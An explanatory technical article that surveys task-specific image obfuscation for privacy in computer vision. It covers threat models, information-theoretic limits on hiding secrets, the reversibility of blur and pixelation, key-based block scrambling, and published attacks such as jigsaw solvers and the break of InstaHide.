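# Task-specific image transformations for privacy: keeping classification accurate, retraining models on protected images, and the limits for face recognition

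## The task, the secret and the attacker

Task-specific image transformation is a privacy technique in computer vision. The owner of an image alters it so that a computer can still do one chosen task, such as recognising an action or finding an object, while people and other programs learn as little as possible about the rest of the picture. This is useful when a camera records more than its purpose requires. For example, a camera installed in a workshop to count planks also films the people carrying them. In *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026) screened 885 records and selected 32 peer-reviewed papers, from 2018 onwards, that present methods for hiding information in recordings of human actions and measure how well they hide it.

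De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry*, describe a system of this kind for factories. One of its uses is ergonomics, where an employer wants to find out whether people lift loads in ways that will injure them. Four cameras recorded twenty volunteers lifting things, producing about 87,000 frames. To score a lift, the software needs the positions of the shoulders, hips and knees, but not the face, the clothes or the room.

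The camera passes each frame to a small computer on the site, where a compact neural network, the *obfuscator*, turns it into a *protected image*. The computer sends on only the protected image. The *task model*, here an off-the-shelf network called YOLOv11, marks the joints on that image, and a standard scoring method turns their positions into a risk score. The engineers left YOLOv11 unchanged, which makes it a *frozen model*, and adapted only the obfuscator. While building the obfuscator, they trained an attack model to rebuild the original frame from the protected one, and tuned the obfuscator to make that reconstruction fail.

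The arrangement beat blurring on cameras aboard driverless warehouse trucks, where the task is to spot people. The frozen model scored about 0.6 on protected images, against less than 0.2 on frames that a blur had made about as anonymous. (The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed people and false alarms.) Anonymity here was measured with PerceptAnon, which imitates human ratings of how anonymous a picture looks, and a picture that looks anonymous may not withstand an attack. The firms that took part also warned that colleagues might still recognise a worker by gait, posture or habits of movement, especially in a small team.

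### Classifiers, accuracy and chance

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by feeding it labelled examples, the training data, and adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce its errors. They then measure its accuracy, the share of right answers, on test data that they held back. This accuracy holds only for inputs that resemble the training data, so it may not hold for protected images if the network was trained on ordinary photographs. Much of the work on protected images deals with this mismatch.

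An attacker's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of the best guess that ignores the image. With two equally common classes, it is 50%. If nine in ten workers at a plant are men, always guessing "man" is right 90% of the time, and an attack model that scores 91% has learned almost nothing. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by measuring the attacker's *advantage*, the absolute difference between how often the attacker answers "yes" when the attribute is present and how often when it is absent. Zero means that the answers carry no information about the attribute, and one means that they reveal it completely. The measure ignores the sign of the difference because an attacker who is always wrong about a yes-or-no attribute only has to reverse the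 answers to be always right.

Two scores therefore describe any scheme. *Utility* is how well the task model performs on protected images compared with originals. *Privacy* is how poorly attackers recover the original image or a *private attribute*, which is something the image reveals that should stay hidden, such as identity, sex or location.

Encryption makes a message unreadable without the key, and anyone with the key can recover all of it. Obfuscation usually has no key, so the intended recipient gets the same altered picture as everyone else, and the protection has to work against the recipient too. Some forms of obfuscation, such as heavy blurring, permanently destroy information. Others only rearrange it so that it is hard to read, and a sufficiently capable attacker may undo the rearrangement.

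A whole-frame blur is *task-agnostic* because it removes the same detail whether the image goes to a plank detector or a face recogniser. The factory obfuscator is *task-specific* because its developers tuned it to keep the information one model uses. Tuning helps, but it doesn't preserve every detail. In the woodworking shop, De Coninck and colleagues found that the detection score fell only from 0.744 to 0.729 for large planks, but from 0.399 to 0.227 for small ones.

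### Where the images go and who attacks them

People protect images for two purposes. The first is to send them to a remote model and get an answer back, as the factory does. The owner keeps control of the process and can quickly replace a weak obfuscator. The second is to release a whole collection so that somebody else can train a model on it. In that case the labels are usually released too, the recipient can study the collection indefinitely, and nobody can recall it when a better attack appears.

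The attacker may be a colleague, a guard or anyone else who comes across the file and looks at it. It may also be the service itself. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main threat to face verification and assumes a server that does its job faithfully but also tries to learn more from the data it receives. An employee with access to the data can do the same. The attacker may also be an outsider who has never had access to the service but can run the obfuscation software at home.

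The outsider is a serious threat because he can run a public photo collection with known labels through the software and train a new model on the results. Such a model is called a *fresh attacker* because it played no part in building the obfuscator. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested fresh attackers on six earlier methods, using motion-sensor recordings instead of pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is what an attack achieves on untouched data, the attack models that came with the methods scored between 0 and 18 at identifying a person's sex, while fresh attackers scored between 56 and 66.

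Guo and colleagues argue that privacy should not depend on the software staying secret. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that security may rest on a secret key but never on a secret method. By that rule, an obfuscator without a key has nothing secret to rely on. Attackers may also have other information, as a foreman has the shift roster. The formal guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove covers only attackers who have nothing but the processed data.

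Ul Amin and colleagues distinguish four goals these attackers can have: inferring an attribute, matching a protected image to a known person, rebuilding the original, and finding out whether a given recording was in the training data. They also report that most papers test only an easy case, with one attribute, one dataset and an attacker who cannot inspect the system. Under 10% test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most of these tests therefore show very little about how well a defence would resist a stronger attack.

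Homomorphic encryption and differential privacy are better known and come with mathematical guarantees, but neither quite fits. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without ever having the picture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, judged that it put a heavy load on the local device and was hard to extend beyond simple classifiers. Ul Amin and colleagues still list computing load, delay and key management as drawbacks of cryptographic methods. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of a computation on a dataset. Adding or removing the record may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. This hides whether somebody was in the training data but, as Wu and colleagues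 pointed out, doesn't stop anyone from inferring sex or identity from a released picture. A stricter local version puts the same limit on any two individual images, but noise strong enough to make all images look alike also makes the task impossible. Even the ordinary version can lower accuracy considerably. For one action recogniser, the survey quotes 76% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 5$ and about 45% at the stricter $\varepsilon = 1$. These drawbacks have led researchers to look for methods that need less computation and lose less accuracy, though with weaker guarantees.

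### Three meanings of "adversarial training"

The phrase covers three procedures that are easy to mix up.

Robustness training defends a classifier against an opponent who makes changes to an image that a person hardly notices but that cause the classifier to mislabel it. Developers produce such images themselves and train the classifier to label them correctly.

Adversarial obfuscator training produces a transformation by training an obfuscator and an attack model at the same time. Training rewards the obfuscator when the task model succeeds and when the attack model fails. (The section on learned transformations explains the alternating steps.) The changes need not be small, and the protected image need not look natural. Another difference, which Wu and colleagues stress, is that fooling one particular model isn't enough, because privacy requires that no model can read the secret. Developers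 can train the obfuscator to make the attack model either wrong or undecided, and *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) sorts earlier methods by this choice. Making it undecided is safer, since a reliably wrong answer can be as informative as a right one.

Retraining adapts the task model to protected images without using an opponent in training. Developers run ordinary training pictures through a finished obfuscator and train the model on the output.

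Retraining resembles robustness training because in both a classifier learns from altered pictures. When the protection is itself a small change meant to mislead a classifier, the two are nearly the same, and the attacker can retrain as easily as the owner can. Guo and colleagues did this against tools that alter face photos to mislead recognition software, training a model on the altered faces until it could recognise them.

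### What the task itself gives away

Some leakage has nothing to do with the quality of the obfuscator. Write $X$ for the original image, $X'$ for the protected one, $U$ for the task label (the action, say) and $S$ for the secret. Suppose that a task model reads $U$ from $X'$ without error. An attacker can then ignore the picture and work from the task model's answer alone. For each label $u$ he guesses the value $s$ that most often goes with it. The probability that the label is $u$ and the guess is right is $\max_s P(u,s)$, and adding up over the labels gives

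$$\text{attacker's accuracy} \;\ge\; \sum_u \max_s P(u,s).$$

The sum is a lower bound because the picture may contain further clues. *Privacy-Aware Guessing Efficiency* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2017) defines the probability of a correct guess by the same sum and uses the fact that further processing can never raise this probability. Since the task model computes $U$ from $X'$, the best guess from $X'$ is at least as good as the best guess from $U$.

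Suppose a workshop has four workers and four machines, and each worker spends 70% of the time at his own machine and 10% at each of the others. A system that perfectly recognises whether someone is sawing, drilling, sanding or gluing, but never shows a human figure, still lets an attacker name the worker correctly 70% of the time, against 25% by chance. The attacker needs to know who usually works at which machine, which he can learn from a roster or a few days of watching.

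In the simplest case, two labels each take two equally common values and agree 80% of the time. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The largest probability for each value of $U$ is 0.4, so the attacker guesses correctly 0.4 + 0.4 = 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose now that the task model is right only 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent of $S$ given $U$. The attacker guesses that the secret equals the task model's answer. This guess is correct when the answer is right and the labels agree, or when the answer is wrong and the labels disagree, so the attacker's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Lowering the task model's accuracy from 100% to 90% therefore lowers the attacker's from 80% to 74%.

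A filter that takes only the label $U$ as its input produces errors of this kind. For two binary variables, Asoodeh and colleagues give the best possible trade-off for such a filter in closed form, and in this example it matches the figures above exactly. Holding the attacker to 60% accuracy limits the task model to being right two times in three, and holding the attacker to 50% forces the task model to guess. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) gives the general result that, for two related binary variables, a filter that works from the label alone and reveals nothing about the secret also reveals nothing about the label.

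An obfuscator has the whole picture as input, though, so it can place its errors where they hide the secret best. Even then, an attacker who guesses that the secret equals the task model's answer is wrong only if that answer is wrong or the two labels disagree. With a 90% accurate task model and labels that disagree 20% of the time, this happens at most 10% + 20% = 30% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors, so the attacker is right at least 70% of the time. In this example, the attacker's accuracy can never fall more than 20 points below the task model's.

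| Task model's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy, if task errors ignore the secret | Lowest attacker's accuracy that any obfuscator can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 60% |
| 70% | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The row for 70% gives the task accuracy when the secret is completely hidden. An obfuscator can reach it by publishing only "0", "1" or a blank. Among images with $S = 1$, 20% have $U = 0$, and the obfuscator marks all of these "0". It marks a quarter of the others "1" and leaves the rest blank. For $S = 0$ it swaps the roles of "0" and "1". Each group then has 20% zeros, 20% ones and 60% blanks, so the output is useless for guessing the secret. The task model is right on every marked image and on half of the blanks, so its accuracy is 40% + 30% = 70%.

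Fairness researchers also reached this limit, by requiring predictions to be independent of a person's group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states that at least one group must then have an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates, where a base rate is how common the label being predicted is in a group. Here 80% of one group and 20% of the other have the label $U = 1$, so the gap is 60 points and at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives a lower bound on the two groups' combined error.

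Zhao and colleagues extend the reasoning to obfuscators that leak a little. If $\text{Acc}_0$ and $\text{Acc}_1$ are the task accuracies in the two groups, then

$$\text{Acc}_0 + \text{Acc}_1 \;\le\; 2 - \tfrac{1}{3} D_{JS} + \text{ADV},$$

where ADV is the advantage of the best possible attacker and $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures from 0 to 1 how differently the task label is distributed in the two groups. The theorem holds for every obfuscator and every classifier, but it is loose. In the worked example $D_{JS}$ is about 0.28, so with no leakage the formula still allows an average accuracy of 95%, when the true ceiling is 70%. Their experiments bear out the direction. On more than 20,000 face photos, with gender as the task and age and ethnicity as secrets, and on census records, no method they tried both hid the secret and kept full accuracy.

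The floor on the attacker's accuracy rises as the secret gets closer to the task. When $U$ and $S$ are the same, the sum becomes $\sum_u P(u) = 1$, and the attacker is right exactly as often as the task model. Face recognition is the most important example, because identity is both the task and the secret. When $U$ and $S$ are independent, the sum drops to the chance level. In principle, an obfuscator can then reduce the attacker to chance, but whether a given one does so has to be tested by experiment.

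In practice, an attacker can do better than the single-image calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, a camera takes many pictures of the same person. If the action varies independently from picture to picture and each one points to the right secret 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time over three pictures and 94% over five. Second, an attacker with a released training set has the labels in plain text. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, when base rates differ between groups, protected pictures that are independent of the secret both overall and among images with the same label contain nothing useful for predicting the label. An accurate scheme can instead aim for pictures that reveal nothing about the secret beyond what the label reveals. The fair baseline for an attack on such a scheme is the result of the calculation above, or chance if the task and secret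 are unrelated.

### The same limits in bits

Most theoretical work puts the aim in terms of mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The task is then to choose the random mapping from $X$ to $X'$ that solves

$$\max\; I(X';U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X';S) \le \epsilon .$$

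Chen and colleagues minimise $I(X';S) - \lambda I(X';U) - \mu I(X';X)$, with weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The last term favours protected images that keep as much of the original as possible, so that they can be used for tasks nobody has named yet. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, instead require $I(X';S) = 0$ and cap $I(X';X)$ at a fixed budget. The cap also limits how much information the protected image can keep about secrets nobody has listed, while Chen and colleagues' last term tends to preserve it.

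The price of hiding follows in one line. Since $I(X';U) \le I(X';S) + I(X';U \mid S)$, and the last term cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about the task label when the secret is known,

$$I(X';U) \;\le\; I(X';S) + H(U \mid S).$$

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result for several task labels at once. In the worked example, an exact task label is worth 1 bit and $H(U \mid S)$ is 0.72 bits, so at least 0.28 bits about the secret must leak. This seemingly small leak raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly from 50% to 80%. Asoodeh and colleagues prefer to measure privacy by the probability of a correct guess because mutual information lacks a clear practical meaning as a privacy measure.

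*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017), a longer treatment of work partly presented in 2015, splits the dependence between data and secret into components. It shows that, when the data has no more possible values than the secret, an obfuscator can leak nothing about the secret and still release some information about the data if and only if the smallest component is zero. This means that some feature of the data must have the same average for every value of the secret. Images have far more possible values than any secret, so they always have such a feature, but it may be useless for the task. Zhong and colleagues show that an obfuscator can keep task information without leaking the secret exactly when probability can be shifted between images in a way that changes how common the task labels are but leaves the secret's distribution the same.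 In the two-label example, one can make "$U=1$, $S=1$" rarer and "$U=0$, $S=1$" more common by the same amount. If $U$ and $S$ are identical, no such shift exists.

Training an obfuscator against an attack model approximates this objective with neural networks. Zhao and colleagues show that if the task model and the attacker could each be any function, this contest would reduce to minimising $H(U \mid X') - \lambda H(S \mid X')$, which is the mutual-information objective up to a constant. A real attack model has limited size and training, and its error can only overstate how uncertain the secret is. A developer who relies on that error may therefore believe a secret is hidden when a better attack would find it.

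## Fixed filters and keyed scrambling

The simplest obfuscators need no training. They apply the same preset formula and setting, such as the width of a blur, to every image. These task-agnostic methods include filters, such as blur and cropping, and scrambling controlled by a secret key.

### Cropping, blur, pixelation and noise

*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, uses a shared notation for the usual filters. $X$ is the original image. $M$ is a mask, a grid with ones where a detector has found something private, such as a face, and zeros elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry.

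$$\text{crop}(X) = X \odot (1-M)$$
$$\text{blur}(X) = X \odot (1-M) + (X * G) \odot M$$
$$\text{pixelate}(X) = X \odot (1-M) + X_{m\times n} \odot M$$
$$\text{DP-Pix}(X) = X \odot (1-M) + (X_{m\times n} + N) \odot M$$

The first term is the same in all four and leaves everything outside the mask unchanged. Cropping fills the private region with black. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights $G$ that fall off with distance along a bell curve. Pixelation divides the region into $m \times n$ blocks and fills each block with its average colour. DP-Pix pixelates, adds a random number $N$ to each block and then blurs the result to make it look better. All four leave a face visible if the detector misses it.

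A colour photo of a face, 112 pixels wide and 112 high, consists of 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Pixelation into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks reduces these to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers. At 8 bits each, they still make 384 bits, and 33 bits are enough to give everyone on earth a different label. Whether the 48 numbers identify somebody depends on how much they vary with the person and how much with the lighting and the camera angle, which only an experiment can show.

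### Why exact blur can be undone and pixelation cannot

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels weakens a pattern that repeats every $L$ pixels by the factor

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/L^2}.$$

This factor may be tiny, but it is never zero, so an attacker who knows $s$ can divide each pattern by its factor and recover the original exactly, provided that the blurred image has unlimited precision.

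The division fails for the finest patterns because image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With $s = 2$, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29% of their strength, so an attacker can amplify them again. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 0.7%. Even at full contrast, this is less than one brightness step, so rounding removes most of it. In practice, a blur therefore removes the finest detail and only weakens the rest.

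Pixelation replaces the 784 values in a block with their average, and many different blocks have the same average. The pixelated picture is itself one of the possible originals, since pixelating it again changes nothing. An attacker can choose among the possible originals only by knowing what faces usually look like.

Mahloujifar and colleagues treat each person as a distribution over all possible pictures of them, and ask how much two people's distributions overlap after filtering. Exact blur is one-to-one, so the overlap doesn't change. Cropping makes the distributions identical. Pixelation can increase the overlap but never reduce it, and sometimes it has no effect. For example, if one "person" is always a black square and the other always a white one, their pixel averages still differ. For pixelation with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove an upper limit on the difference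 between the distributions that is inversely proportional to $\sigma^2$.

### Testing the filters on digits and licence plates

The reversal attack in *Privacy Blur* starts from random noise $x$, applies the same blur $G$ with the same settings $p$, and compares the result with the blurred picture $y$. It then adjusts $x$ step by step to shrink the difference:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x,p) \rVert .$$

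The difficulty is in how real software computes the blur. The popular PIL library approximates a Gaussian blur with three averaging passes along the rows and three along the columns, rounding after each one. Mahloujifar and colleagues rebuilt these steps so that the error signal can flow backwards through them, and treated rounding as if it changed nothing. They assume the attacker knows the exact code, settings and mask. This is the worst case, but it is plausible because some publishers release their blurring code along with the data.

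They show a few reconstructed faces as illustrations but, to avoid identifying real people, measured success on handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates. A character-recognition model trained on clean pictures was tested on each picture before and after reversal. In a second test, the discrimination attack, they trained a new model (a fresh attacker) on filtered digits with the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of characters each model got right.

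| Filter | Plates, before → after reversal | House numbers, after reversal | House numbers, new reader | Handwritten digits, after reversal | Handwritten digits, new reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 35 → 88 | 84.2 | 84 | 79.8 | 97.6 |
| Heavier blur | 26 → 60 | 55.4 | 72 | 58.8 | 95.8 |
| Pixelation 4 × 4 | 24.6 → 24.6 | 25.9 | 55.1 | 23.4 | 83.5 |
| Pixelation 2 × 2 | 23 → 23 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 14.7 | 51.2 |
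| Pixelation 1 × 1 | 22 → 22 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 22.1 |

The plate reader scores 22% even when a plate is reduced to a single flat colour, so 22% is the baseline for that column. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that the reader learnt the fixed layout of European plates and uses it to guess. For house numbers the baseline is 19.6%, the share of the most common digit.

The most striking result, the jump from 35% to 88%, was for a very light blur, with a radius of one fiftieth of the plate's diagonal. The digits are a better guide to what happens to faces, because their lighter blur had a radius of one tenth of the diagonal, the same setting that an earlier project used to blur the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Reversing the blur on the digits raised accuracy from 47.8% to 79.8% for handwriting and from 56.8% to 84.2% for house numbers.

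Pixelation is hard to reverse, as the theory predicts, but a model trained on pixelated images may still recognise what they show. At 4 × 4 pixelation, a model trained on clean images classified 25.9% of house numbers and 23.4% of handwritten digits correctly, while one trained on pixelated images reached 55.1% and 83.5%. Adding noise of 0.04 lowered the second model's accuracy only to 49.2% and 80.9%. The plates had too few labelled characters for this second kind of training, so the 24.6% accuracy shows only that a model trained on clean plates fails on pixelated ones. Faces offer far more candidates than ten digits, which should make the attacker's job harder, but the study has no figures for faces.

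### What altered faces cost a model in training

The same study measures how much worse a model performs when the faces in its training pictures are altered. The first column of the table below gives the accuracy of a standard network trained to classify ImageNet photos. The second gives the accuracy of MetaCLIP, which was trained from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned images and then classified unaltered ImageNet photos without further training. The last two give average precision for drawing boxes around objects and for matching pixels to points on the human body.

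| Treatment of faces | ImageNet | MetaCLIP on ImageNet | Object boxes | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.85 | 64.83 | 38.6 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | 64.35 | 37.7 | 61.7 |
| Pixelation 1 × 1 | 75.36 | 64.83 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix 4 × 4 | 75.33 | 64.67 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| Cropping | 75.09 | 64.38 | 37.7 | 61.0 |

The results of Mahloujifar and colleagues do not support their conclusion that blur is the most useful of the filters and cropping the least. Blur has the lowest score in both ImageNet columns and ties with cropping for last place on object boxes. It leads only on body pose, by 0.3 points. The differences between the filters are also so small that they may be due to chance, since accuracy usually varies between training runs and they report one figure per filter.

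The pixelation in this table is 1 × 1, which replaces the whole face with its average colour. Cropping also replaces the face with a single colour, so their similar scores are unsurprising. There is no usefulness figure for plain 4 × 4 pixelation, the setting used in the licence-plate comparison.

Accuracy drops little because the tasks barely depend on faces. ImageNet labels pictures by the objects in them, and a teapot is still visible when a black square covers the head of the person holding it. Pose estimation, which does depend on the head, lost about two points. Hiding the face doesn't necessarily hide the person's identity. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose shirt number identifies him, and leave such indirect clues out of their study.

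### Scrambling with a secret key

In learnable image encryption, the owner scrambles the whole picture with a secret key. The scrambled picture keeps all the information but looks like coloured static. A model then learns directly from the scrambled pictures, without the key. *Beyond Classification* (Ranke, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) breaks the main schemes down into five operations. All the schemes start by cutting the image into square blocks, typically 16 × 16 pixels.

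- Pixel shuffling rearranges the pixels inside each block in an order that the key sets.
- Block shuffling moves whole blocks to new places in the picture.
- Rotation turns each block by a multiple of 90° and may also mirror it.
- Colour swapping exchanges the red, green and blue values within a block.
- Inversion turns a brightness value $v$ into $255 - v$ at the pixels that the key selects, as in a photographic negative.

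| Scheme | Pixel shuffling | Inversion | Block shuffling | Rotation | Colour swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka (2018) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Extended Tanaka (2020) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Encryption-then-compression | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Encryption-then-compression keeps neighbouring pixels together within each block, so ordinary image compression, which exploits their similarity, still works after the scrambling. The two Tanaka schemes destroy that similarity, and both include an adaptation network, a small extra network that helps the classifier process the scrambled blocks.

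Vision transformers cope with scrambling better than older networks do. A convolutional network detects edges by comparing neighbouring pixels, which pixel shuffling separates. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, writes the pixels of each patch as a list $x$, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix $E$. Suppose that each patch is one encryption block and that the key shuffles every block in the same way. The shuffling then amounts to multiplying $x$ by a matrix $P$ that only reorders entries, and a network that uses $P^{\top}E$ instead of $E$ computes

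$$(xP)(P^{\top}E) = xE,$$

exactly what it would have computed from the original. The transformer also adds a code to each patch to mark its position, and reordering these codes cancels the block shuffling in the same way. Training on scrambled images can find such a solution without anyone handing over the key. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) extends the idea from reordering to a general matrix, which mixes the values of a block as well as moving them.

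Applying the same matrix to every block helps the transformer, but it also helps an attacker. A 16 × 16 colour block has 768 values. An attacker who obtains some originals and their encrypted versions can write one set of linear equations per block and solve for the matrix once there are 768 independent blocks. A 224 × 224 image has 196 blocks, so four images could be enough, though real photos contain many similar blocks and would probably require more. Using a different key for each image defeats this attack, as *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) points out.

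### The jigsaw-solver attack

Scrambling an image's blocks with a very long key can still give very little protection. There are 196! ways to arrange 196 blocks, about $2^{1215}$, which is too many for any computer to try. But a computer can reassemble the image like a jigsaw, by matching the edges of neighbouring blocks. The 2022 overview describes solvers that also handle rotated, inverted and colour-swapped blocks. It reports that they perform poorly when the blocks are small and numerous, or when the image has fewer colour channels to compare.

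Chuman and Kiya (2022), in *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption*, showed that shuffling pixels to scramble the edges doesn't stop jigsaw puzzle solvers when one pixel key serves the whole image. The scheme they attacked shuffles 16 × 16 blocks, splits each into four 8 × 8 quarters and shuffles the pixels of every quarter in the same way. The quarters stay in place within their block, so the attacker knows which ones were side by side.

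The attack first works out the pixel order. It takes one pixel position in the left quarters and one in the right quarters, and adds up the squared differences between their values over all blocks. If the two positions were neighbours across the boundary, their values are almost always similar, so the sum is small. The attack uses this test to find the four corners of a quarter, then the edges, then the inside. A standard jigsaw solver then puts the blocks together.

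Chuman and Kiya tested the attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. They scored the recovered images by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The jigsaw solver alone reached 0.35, and the full attack reached 0.97. Enlarging the photos this much makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so the attack probably works less well on photos that were large to begin with.

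### Keys that change with every image

The obvious fix is to stop reusing the pixel key. Older schemes couldn't do this, because a model trained on one key fails on images scrambled with another. In *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer*, Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025) solved the problem by fine-tuning the model on images that each had their own random pixel key. Clients can then generate a new key for each image, send the encrypted image and discard the key. The model scored over 90% on CIFAR-10. Compared with older schemes when every client has its own key, Hirose and colleagues report accuracy gains of 82% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on 30 classes of the harder Tiny ImageNet. Encrypting an image took 0.03 seconds. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026) applies the approach to labelling every pixel of an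 image.

The scheme still requires all clients and the model's creator to share a block-shuffling key. Because a client could leak it, Hirose and colleagues tested an attack that uses the key to try to restore the pixel order, and the attack failed.

Anyone who has the block key can also get a small grey version of the original without restoring the pixel order. They can put the blocks back in place and average each 8 × 8 sub-block, which gives a 28 × 28 image. This works because shuffling the pixels of a block doesn't change their average, and swapping the three colours doesn't change the average brightness. With 16 × 16 sub-blocks, which lowered the accuracy, the image is 14 × 14.

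The same argument applies to any method that only shuffles pixels within small windows. Anyone can compute a pixelated copy from the shuffled picture, so shuffling hides no more than pixelation with blocks of the same size. Once the client discards the key, the picture is in effect what Ranke and colleagues call a locally orderless image, which keeps the colours in each window but not their arrangement. They class this as irreversible obfuscation, not encryption.

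### Choosing the windows by region

*You Can Use But Cannot Recognize* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents VisualMixer, which shuffles pixels within windows of different sizes in the same picture and keeps no key. It chooses the windows using *visual feature entropy*, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels in a region, which is low for clear sky and high for fur. Li and colleagues reason that a picture with a higher score after shuffling is harder to recognise.

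VisualMixer works down from large regions to small ones. If a region's score is no higher than the median, VisualMixer shuffles it in one large window. Otherwise, it splits the region and examines the parts, down to a minimum size set by the owner's privacy target. (One passage of the paper states the opposite rule, but the algorithm and experiments follow this one.) VisualMixer therefore shuffles smooth areas heavily but detailed areas only lightly, to keep their structure recognizable to the model.

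Li and colleagues trained six networks on each of three datasets and report an average accuracy loss of 2.35 percentage points. The loss varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet fell from 97.2% to 90.2%, while the weaker VGG stayed at 82.6%. The average loss is about 3.2 points on the two photo datasets alone, because the third dataset, handwritten digits, is easy to classify. Object detection suffered more, with the YOLOv5 detector's mean average precision dropping from 0.562 to 0.441, mainly because it missed more objects.

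The case for privacy is weaker than the case for accuracy. Li and colleagues found that programs for reassembling shredded documents could not restore the pictures, and they calculate that the pixels in a 6 × 6 window can be arranged in more than $2^{128}$ ways. But shuffling the pixels within a window does not change their average. In the example that Li and colleagues use to motivate the design, the windows are 8 × 8 in smooth areas and 2 × 2 in detailed ones. Averaging the 2 × 2 windows gives a half-size copy of the detailed areas, which in a photo of a person may well include the face.

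### Mixing images together

Another fixed method hides pictures by blending them. Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, computed $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j$ from pairs of training pictures and combined this with blur, noise, pixelation or shuffling. To decide how much obfuscation was enough, they asked 24 people to recognise obfuscated pictures and compared the answers with several similarity scores. People generally failed to recognise the pictures once $1 - \text{SSIM}$ exceeded about 0.61 to 0.66.

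In a test with cats and dogs, a network trained on unaltered pictures was 93.4% accurate. With noise and mixing, accuracy was 91.3% at a privacy score of 0.65. With pixelation and mixing, accuracy was only 67.7%, at a lower privacy score of 0.59, so the choice of filter matters a great deal even when the pictures look about equally obscure. Blur was again reversible. A standard deblurring filter cut the privacy score of blurred mixtures by 43% on average, to 0.41, well inside the range where people recognise the content.

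InstaHide, a scheme from 2020 that won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize, adds a random sign flip to the mixture. It publishes

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \odot (\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k),$$

where pixel values lie on both sides of zero and $\sigma$ is a fresh random pattern of $+1$ and $-1$. Some of the $x_i$ may come from a public collection. Networks can learn from the result, at least on small pictures. Li and colleagues measured 90.0% for ResNet on CIFAR-10, though a vision transformer stayed at chance.

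Raynal and colleagues suspected that an attacker could detect the flipped pixels and fill them in from their neighbours. The attack that broke InstaHide, which a team led by Nicholas Carlini published later in 2020, handled the flips more simply. It took the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the sign pattern. The team then trained a network to judge whether two published mixtures contained the same private picture, and grouped the mixtures accordingly. Each mixture in a group is another equation for the same unknown pixels, and with enough equations the team could solve for the picture. In a public challenge with 5,000 mixtures made from 100 private images, they recovered recognisable versions of the originals.

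The attack matters beyond InstaHide because training usually goes through the data many times, and these schemes publish new mixtures each time. A trained network found the mixtures with a common source, although Raynal and colleagues had argued that this would take an impractical number of comparisons.

### Noise in the leading bits

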